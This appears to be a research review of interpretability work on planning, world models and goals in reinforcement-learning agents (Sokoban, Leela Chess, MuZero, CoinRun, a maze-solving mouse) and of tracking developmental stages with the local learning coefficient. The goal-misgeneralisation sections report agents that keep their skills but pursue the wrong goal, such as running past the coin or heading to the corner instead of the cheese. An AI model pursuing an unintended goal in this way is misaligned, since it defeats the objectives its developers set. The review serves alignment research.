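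The account also suggested a way to fix the agent's planning on larger boards. The agent trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones the activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, before the path is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15×15 to 25×25, and the largest version of another level from 20×20 to 40×40. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports that 1.2 works and that 1.4 can leave the plan stuck in a loop. The team tested the change on a few hand-built levels, and had to replace the network's final layers with a simpler action predictor because the originals accept only 10×10 boards.

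Several of Taufeeque and colleagues' results indicate how much of the behaviour remains unexplained, though they don't give a single figure. About 22% of the channels have no label. A linear combination of board features and future moves predicted the activations of box-movement channels with a correlation of 0.66 and those of agent-movement channels with 0.51. The researchers consider these lower bounds. Their analysis also mostly ignores a second memory inside each layer, although fixing that memory at its average value cut the solve rate by 21.3%. They can't say when or why the agent switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan. So the description is much better at explaining how a route for one box forms than how the agent coordinates four boxes.

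The paper also calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that it searches for routes is strong, but the tests above concern how boxes get to targets and don't show whether anything in the network represents the goal itself.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a much larger network, with 109 million parameters, from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that works like AlphaZero. They turned off the engine's search and examined only the network that proposes moves. This version of the network learned to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier network, so its look-ahead may be a compressed copy of that search, whereas the Sokoban agent had no search to imitate.

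The team used about 22,500 puzzles with one best line of play that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the second move by the player who starts. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Leela keeps separate activations for each square, so the team could copy the activations for one square at one layer from the altered position into a run on the original. They then measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. Log odds are ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives the move.

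The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

The team also found a component called an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. That is a large effect for such a small change, though it was smaller in most puzzles. Probes predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained network.

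Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They don't describe the algorithm or test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Because they selected difficult puzzles that Leela solves, the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's square had some effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was strongest when each of the opponent's replies landed on the square the player had just moved to, as in a series of captures. It almost disappeared when the player's own final move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The evidence for the seventh move is weak because probe accuracy was low, though better than on a random network.

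Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. This is some evidence that the network weighs alternatives, which the earlier study had not tested. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The strong dependence on puzzle type makes pattern matching harder to rule out. However, the same head responds to similar patterns at different distances into the future, which suggests a reusable procedure.

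A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), accepts that Leela looks ahead but questions how much this determines its moves. The study applied Leela's output layers to the activations at each earlier layer to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output was wrong. The evidence for look-ahead was similar in these "forgotten" puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and the same attention head still mattered.

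Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, which Leela usually replaced with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the last layers favour safe play and override the solution. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because in a general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The last layers still improve play overall. In a tournament between the layers, the second-last layer's moves earned a rating of 1,670, while the full network's earned 2,268.

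The wrong answers don't seem to come from the training objective. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on those positions would have rewarded the solution. A researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it controlled the output would have mispredicted the network's move in all of these puzzles.

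### What learned world models predict

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, learns a separate model of its environment instead of receiving the rules of the game. One function turns the current situation into a list of numbers called a latent state, a second predicts the next latent state and reward for a given action, and a third estimates the policy and value from a latent state. MuZero then searches through these predicted states. A researcher can easily find the planning component, but the latent states need not describe the board or screen, because training requires only that the predictions of rewards, values and policies be right.

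He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such models predict reward. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, saving the weights at several points in training. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the true discounted reward with the model's prediction:

error = | Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ |, for k from 0 to h − 1

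where rₖ is the real reward at step k and uₖ is the reward the model predicts. To evaluate a whole policy, they averaged the differences over the action sequences it would produce before taking the absolute value.

MuZero's learned models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies well, and they became less accurate as the policy differed more from the one that had collected the training data. This limits how much MuZero can improve by planning, because a better policy may involve actions whose results the model predicts badly. The search partly avoids this problem by favouring actions to which the policy network gives high probability, where the model is also more accurate. Planning outperformed the policy network alone throughout training, but as He and colleagues point out, some of that gain may come from the value network that the search also uses.

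*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes an attempt to reconstruct observations from MuZero's latent states. The errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, and the reconstructions became much worse beyond five steps, the number used in training. Errors grew less in board games than in Atari games. They were also generally larger for states from early in training than for recent ones, perhaps because the model fits the situations the current agent meets and becomes less accurate on those it no longer meets.

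A newer study asks whether success at a task requires an accurate model at all. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems that learn to predict latent states, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must have different latent states, and predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding what happened:

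f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here f is the true effect of action a in state s, r converts a state to a latent state, and f̂ is the learned prediction. To measure the second condition, the researchers let the model predict many steps without new observations. They then calculated the r² between its predicted latent states and those it inferred from the real observations.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards while scoring very low on this measure, even a few steps ahead. With image inputs, all three systems' predictions for the cart and pole departed from the real movement within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Probes could still read positions from the latent states, with errors of mostly 0–7% of a shuffled baseline. Errors for velocities were higher, at 3–22%.

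A probe on the current latent state can therefore succeed even if the model predicts the future badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by planning with a perfect simulator and adding noise to its predictions. Decoding stayed perfect while the reward fell. However, a low score on their measure doesn't always mean that the learned dynamics are wrong. When they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoding of the starting state, the score fell sharply while the reward could stay high. Their main tests also used actions from a random policy, so the results show the models' accuracy on varied behaviour rather than on the agent's own.

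### Following a mechanism back through training

Nearly all accounts of planning circuits come from finished networks. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on one finished version of Leela. The detailed Sokoban description also comes from a single finished network, although Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four others trained from different random seeds. For MuZero, He and colleagues did save the weights during training, but they measured the accuracy of the network's predictions and did not examine the circuits that produce them.

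The exception is a short analysis of the winner-takes-all mechanism in the Sokoban network. At each checkpoint, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the average weight connecting a direction's channels to themselves ("self") and to the channels of other directions ("cross"). They combined the two as

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The score equals +1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second is negative, as the mechanism requires. It rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Once the signs are right, the score does not depend on the size of the weights, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score the same as the final weights of about 0.5 and −0.2. The result therefore shows when the pattern appeared, but the mechanism may have become strong enough to choose between routes much later.

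The analysis relies on channels that the researchers labelled in the finished network, and an early checkpoint may use those channels for something else. For a fuller history, researchers would need to relabel the channels at each checkpoint. Taufeeque and colleagues already have an automatic method, which assigns a label when the channel predicts future moves well enough, but its labels only partly match their manual ones. Researchers would also need to measure the extension and stopping kernels and repeat the ablations on the same levels at every checkpoint. Because early agents solve few levels, the change in the probability of the next move would be a more sensitive measure than the fall in the solve rate.

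Leela poses a different problem, because an early checkpoint would fail most of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles the network failed to solve because they had no reason to expect it to represent the best line in those positions. Researchers could instead record the line each checkpoint would play and patch the squares on that line. They would also have to search all the attention heads again, since the one that matters in the finished network may have had another role earlier. A fair comparison of learned world models would test every checkpoint on a fixed set of action sequences as well as on the agent's own behaviour, because that behaviour may simply have become easier to predict.

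## Finding what an agent's network is aiming at

A network can plan well and still pursue the wrong goal, and its score won't reveal this if the right goal would earn the same reward in training. Researchers have studied this mainly in two simple video games, first by changing the game after training and then by looking for the goal inside the network.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They also trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, and the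 trained mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure, goal misgeneralisation, from a loss of capability. An agent that falls into lava on an unfamiliar level has lost a skill. One that dodges every hazard and ignores the coin still has its skills but is using them for something else. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R, or it comes from a "device" d, a policy with no goal:

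p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. In a small gridworld, this test gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that kept going to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly everywhere else. The sums are intractable in larger environments, so researchers usually judge by watching the agent's behaviour.

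Watching an agent play can mislead us about what it is aiming at, because an agent that ignores the coin still collects it whenever the coin is in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the standard agent being better at avoiding hazards.

More varied training makes the problem less likely. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax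 Regret* (2025) uses a version of the maze with adjustable variety, placing the cheese at random with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

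### The channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these maze networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and takes a picture of the maze as input. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. The researchers moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose high activations moved with it.

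The researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, and activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, they checked the mouse's most likely move at the "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and 11% when they matched. The channels therefore respond mostly to the cheese, but also to something else.

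A broader measurement, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave weaker support. The replacement changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it matched. Replacing 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

Next, the team tried to move the apparent goal. They set a single activation in one channel, number 55, to +5.5 at a chosen location. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

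P = [π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₜ|sₜ)]^(1/t)

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability of the correct move at step i of the shortest path, which has t steps. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they made smaller edits to all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. A mouse with a 65% chance of making each correct move would complete a ten-step path without any deviation only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after a pause or detour.

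The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that the researchers did not find.

### Steering the mouse by subtraction

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse without choosing individual channels. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then added a multiple of this "cheese vector" to the activations h as the mouse moved through the maze:

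v_cheese = h(maze with cheese) − h(maze without cheese)

h′ = h + α v_cheese

Across 100 mazes, the probability of heading for the cheese at the decision square fell substantially with α = −1 and did not change with α = +1. Mini and colleagues plot these probabilities but do not give an overall success rate.

Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. So subtracting the vector seems to remove the information that cheese is in a particular place, not a general tendency to seek cheese.

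To compute a "top-right vector", the researchers edited the maze to open a path to the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. (The main text reverses the subtraction, but the order in the appendix, used here, fits the reported effect.) Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

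### One goal or several influences

In 5,239 mazes with a decision square and the cheese outside its training region, the mouse reached the cheese rather than going to the corner 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues tried to predict its choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when any of the three measures was smaller. The straight-line distance from the decision square helped to predict its choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An agent looking for the shortest path would not use straight-line distance, since cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away.

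The evidence favours several influences that depend on the maze over a single goal. The mouse went to the cheese in most mazes but ignored it in more than a quarter of them, so neither the cheese nor the corner can be its only goal. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add some evidence that the corner attracts the agent even without cheese. With no cheese in the maze, a network from the same collection moved up with a probability of over 80%. When a left turn led towards the corner and moving up did not, it turned left with a probability of 96%. They tested only a few mazes, most of them designed for the purpose.

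Mini and colleagues describe these influences as "context-dependent goals", but a single rule could produce much the same behaviour, such as going to the cheese if it looks close and otherwise heading up and to the right. Predictions based on the three distances are also wrong for more than one choice in six, and in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

It is also unclear whether the 11 channels represent a goal. They indicate where the cheese is, but the mouse sometimes ignores that location, whether it is the real one or one set by editing the channels. Some later part of the network must determine whether the mouse goes there, but Mini and colleagues did not identify it or find specific channels for the corner. The channels work as a goal representation when the mouse is heading for the cheese, but otherwise they are closer to perception. These findings all come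 from one kind of network in one game. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* takes the same approach to an agent that collects coloured keys, and calls replication in other environments and architectures the most critical target for future work.

### Tracing value estimates to objects on the screen

Many agents also have a value function, and researchers can look at which objects raise or lower its estimate. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) for an agent that had played CoinRun for about two billion steps and failed only one level in 200. Since the coin is the only reward, the agent's value estimate is roughly its probability of completing the level.

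They started from one hidden layer. If A(x) is the layer's list of activations for the picture x, and F is the rest of the calculation, then the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The contribution of each activation is

A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where the multiplication is separate for each activation. In practice, the researchers scaled the activations up from zero in ten steps. At each step they measured how strongly the value responded to a small change in each activation, then averaged the results and multiplied by the activation itself. The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference between the estimate and what the network would output if the layer were silent.

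A layer has too many activations to inspect one by one, so Hilton and colleagues used a standard technique to group the channels into a few recurring combinations. They labelled each group by looking at the parts of game pictures that activated it most, and found groups for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. Because each activation belongs to a position in the picture, they could highlight the objects that raised or lowered the estimate. Coins usually raised it and enemies usually lowered it. The method also explained some errors. In one level, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

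To check these labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to block a chosen combination of channels from reaching the next layer, then tested each edited agent on 10,000 levels. Blocking the buzzsaw combination raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies barely changed. Blocking the combination for left-moving enemies raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. The agent therefore did use these features to avoid hazards. However, when they made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited agent must have had another way to detect them. They did not edit the coin feature, which would have been more relevant to the agent's goal.

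Hilton and colleagues also found that they could interpret more of an agent's features when it had trained on more levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. On average, the researchers could interpret about 20% of the features with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, the agents' success on new levels rose from about 63% to 99%. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training forces a network to learn general features, which people can recognise, instead of memorising particular levels, but they call this hypothesis "highly unproven". The judgements were subjective, the judges could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and the team stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear.

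If the hypothesis is right, it applies separately to each aspect of the game. The levels varied in layout, and the readable features were the objects that make up a layout. A network can have readable features without having the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained their agent on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the end, and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

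### When the value estimate and the policy disagree

A value estimate that rises when a coin appears does not show that the agent is trying to get the coin. In normal CoinRun levels, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The estimate would be almost the same either way, but the attribution would be very different.

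Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was aiming for the coin or the wall at the end of the level by comparing its value estimates for 950 pictures with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Judging by its value function, this agent seemed to be aiming for the wall.

They then let the agent walk through the wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent acting to maximise it would have stopped there or turned back. But the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its policy was to move right regardless of the value estimate or the reward, which was for the coin.

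The training method allows the value estimate and the policy to disagree. During training, the value estimate helps judge whether an action turned out better than expected. After training, the policy chooses actions without using that estimate. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, next to the wall, so training never tested what the policy would do past the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that even a perfectly accurate value function would not rule out a misdirected policy.

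### How the order of training affects the goal

An agent's goal can also depend on what it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. There were 108 agents, or 298 including those that trained with an extra object that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts.

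Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and used the difference between two objects' scores to predict which one the agent would choose more often. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7% of the pairs that hadn't been used to calculate the scores. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did.

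Goals from the first stage persisted after the second stage, even when the second goal shared no features with the first. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they learned less about the second goal's other feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Each training stage raises the value of its goal to a fixed target t. In a simplified version, where every feature is equally easy to learn, the weights w change to

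w′ = w + [(t − φ·w) / |φ|²] φ

where φ contains a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. Suppose t is 4, all weights start at 0 and the first goal is a red cross. "Red" and "cross" each rise to 2. If the second goal is a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 2, so the remaining 2 points are split between its features. "Black" rises to 1 and "cross" to 3. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4, even though it trained on black crosses last. If the stages are reversed, so are the values.

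In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the weight of another. Brown and Young compared its predictions with those of versions that ignore part of the training history. The table gives the average error, measured by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed choices.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
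| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 |

Earlier training matters, because using only the last stage makes the predictions much worse. The order of the stages matters less overall. Reversing them can change an agent's preferences considerably when the goals share a feature, but a model that ignores order predicts the whole set of choices almost as well as the full model. The gap between the two models was larger when Brown and Young fitted them only to agents with one training stage and then predicted the choices of agents with two (0.185 for the full model and 0.202 for the model that ignores order).

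This study is entirely behavioural. The weights in the model summarise the agents' choices, and Brown and Young did not look for those weights inside the networks. Many different goals could explain the same choices. The study also used one type of network, one training algorithm, at most two stages and one random seed per agent. The results still give researchers a reason to look for goals from every stage of training, because the last reward may reveal little about what the agent learned to pursue earlier.

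### Following a goal through training

Very little published work, even from 2025 and 2026, appears to follow a goal representation through a reinforcement-learning agent's checkpoints. Mini and colleagues studied a fully trained network. In Elliott and colleagues' work, the mouse's apparent goal changed from the corner to the cheese during training, but their analysis centres on the geometry of the training objective.

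*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes close to tracking an agent's goals during reinforcement learning. It describes a network trained to predict sequences of goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. The data did not label the subgoals, but linear probes could increasingly detect them as training went on. Probe accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network's layers. The measurements cover different training steps as well as different layers, but only while the network was learning to predict, before any reinforcement learning.

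Brown and Young's agents would be a good starting point for directly testing whether the first goal persists because the agent still uses the same representation of it. Each two-stage agent began as a copy of a one-stage agent, so researchers could find the channels that track the first goal, then check whether editing those channels still redirects the agent after the second stage.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether researchers can find goals inside networks, because many different networks can pursue the same goal. It describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given only the weights could not identify which task each network had learned. This is a good reason not to expect the same goal to look alike in separately trained networks. It is weaker evidence against the maze studies, which examined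 activations in a single network and tested them by intervention. Checkpoints from one training run also share a history, which should make them easier to compare, although their representations can still drift.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigated a grid towards a goal. Probes could detect the goal's location, the agent's position and several planned moves in the model's activations. But copying activations from one run into another did not reliably change the agent's behaviour. This may be because a language model can reread the description of the grid at every step and so recover the original goal after an edit.

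## Detecting stages of development from the geometry of the training objective

Probes detect only the concepts that researchers thought to define, so they can miss a major change in the network. Researchers can instead track one number that depends on the whole network and should shift when the network reorganises, then examine the checkpoints where it shifts.

The leading candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing, as they do in neural networks.

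### Measuring how many nearby weights do almost as well

Once training has reached a set of weights, most small changes to them make performance slightly worse, but some have no effect because different weights can compute the same function. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes this as a question of how many parameter settings are almost as good as the best one.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, make this precise for networks that learn from a fixed dataset by minimising an error, called the loss. They define V(ε) as the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. In the simplest case, as ε shrinks towards zero,

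V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. Two small examples show what it measures. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so reducing ε to a sixteenth of its value also reduces the volume to a sixteenth. With a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same reduction in ε only halves the volume. Much more room is left in the second case because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the other one is.

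A low LLC therefore means the solution is simple, in the sense that its weights don't have to be very precise. Halving an already small error takes about λ extra bits of precision. In classical statistical models, λ is always half the number of parameters, so it can't distinguish one solution from another. In a neural network, λ depends on the solution and the training data.

Lau and colleagues checked their method of estimating λ against known values in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true values for most other networks are unknown, so for those they rely on comparisons between similar models. They found that the LLC could differ between image classifiers whose training losses were all near zero, and that training settings which gave lower LLCs also gave better accuracy on new images.

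### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret. After n trajectories (recorded episodes), the learner's probabilities are

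p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w)

where Gₙ(w) is the regret of the policy with weights w, estimated from the trajectories, and φ(w) is the learner's probability for w before it has any data.

Estimating this regret is harder than estimating a loss, because the policy produces its own data. A trajectory that an earlier policy often produced might be rare under the new policy being assessed. To correct for this, Elliott and colleagues multiply each trajectory's regret by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the earlier one. The environment's part cancels out, which leaves only the probabilities of the agent's actions. If a trajectory has two moves, and the earlier policy gave each a probability of 0.5 while the new one gives each 0.9, its weight is (0.9/0.5)², or 3.24.

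The next step is to add up the learner's probability over a small region of weights around a local minimum w*, where no small change reduces the regret. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of this total before normalisation, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for large n,

Fₙ ≈ n Gₙ(w*) + λ log n

The regret term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n. With little data, a simple policy can have the lower free energy despite its higher regret. As data accumulate, the regret term outweighs the complexity term.

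Suppose a complex policy's regret is 0.08 lower than a simple policy's, and its LLC is 10 higher. The complex policy becomes the more probable one when 0.08n exceeds 10 log n, at about n = 842 using natural logarithms. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds are about 17 to 1 for the simple policy at n = 800 and about 53 to 1 for the complex one at n = 900. Elliott and colleagues call a switch like this a Bayesian phase transition.

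The same formula may explain why an agent might keep pursuing the wrong goal. If two policies behave differently only in rare situations, the gap in their average regret is small. Reducing the gap in the example from 0.08 to 0.008 would delay the switch until about n = 11,700. Elliott and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may sometimes arise this way, with the learner preferring a simple policy with the wrong goal over a more complex one with the right goal.

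### The theory's assumptions

The proof assumes that no possible trajectory earns more than the best achievable expected return from its starting position. This rules out games of chance, where a lucky player can beat the best possible average. The assumption holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, as in the mouse's grid. The free-energy formula also requires a limit on how much the reweighted regrets vary. That limit follows automatically for optimal policies, but researchers have to verify it for suboptimal ones, including the simple policy in the example.

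The theorem also requires the policy to depend on the weights through analytic functions, which are smooth in a strong sense. Elliott and colleagues' network doesn't meet this condition because it uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a sharp corner at zero. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the agent in their experiment.

A larger gap separates the idealised learner from ordinary training. The idealised learner considers all possible weights at once and can switch to a distant region as soon as the balance of probability changes. Gradient training moves one set of weights in small steps, and it can remain near a poor policy because no small step leads away from it. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that how the two processes are related is an open problem. They use the theory only to predict qualitatively that regret should fall in sudden drops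 separated by plateaus, and that the LLC should rise at each drop.

### Three phases of the mouse's policy

They tested these predictions on the mouse in the open grid, a simplified version of the mazes used to study goal misgeneralisation. The cheese can be anywhere in a fraction α of episodes and is in the top-left corner in the rest. For their main example, they say the cheese is in the corner in about a third of episodes, but their reported α of 0.6 implies 40%.

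The mouse's policy stayed nearly constant for long periods and changed quickly in between. To identify the phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues measured how far each checkpoint's action probabilities were from those of several policies they had described in advance. They then estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase, in 25 runs that differed only in random seed.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
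|---|---|---|---|
| Up-left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC estimate rose rapidly and regret fell sharply at each transition, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They had chosen the settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced both transitions, and 23 runs passed through all three phases.

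The sequence was different under other settings. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 combinations of α and the discount factor γ. With α at 0.6 or 0.7 and γ at 0.99, the agents skipped the corner phase and went straight from the up-left policy to the cheese. With α at 0.7 and γ at 0.98, only some agents skipped it. If the cheese is always placed at random, nothing in training favours the corner, and they say the intermediate phases do not appear.

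The results support the predicted order of the policies, but not the timing the formula gives if taken literally. In the corner phase, the mouse misses the cheese whenever the cheese is below the mouse or to its right. By a cautious calculation, this makes its regret at least 0.28 higher than the cheese policy's. With that regret difference and an LLC difference of about 200, the formula predicts a switch before 7,000 episodes. Each training update uses 9,600 episodes, so the switch should come within the first update. But the mouse in the main example was still in the corner phase after 2,000 updates, or roughly 19 million episodes.

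The LLC estimates may be inaccurate, and the formula's prediction depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would make the predicted switch come earlier. But the discrepancy is so large that the mouse probably stayed in the corner phase because gradient training was slow to find a way out. The idealised learner would have had enough data to prefer the cheese policy long before the mouse left that phase.

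### How the researchers estimated the LLC

To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues started from its weights and took thousands of small random steps. Each step also included a pull towards lower regret and a pull back towards the checkpoint, so the walk explored nearby weights that still performed reasonably well. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average regret during the walk − regret at the checkpoint)

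where nβ, which they set to 1,000, controls how strongly the walk favours low regret. If changing the weights hardly affects the agent's performance, the estimate is small.

The walk can go wrong in several ways. It may train the agent and find better weights than the checkpoint's, or it may drift so far that the policy is no better than an arbitrary one. If it stays too close to the checkpoint, random noise hides any difference in regret. The noise was greater than in supervised learning, so the team used five walks for each checkpoint instead of the usual four. Each walk had 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels used at every step.

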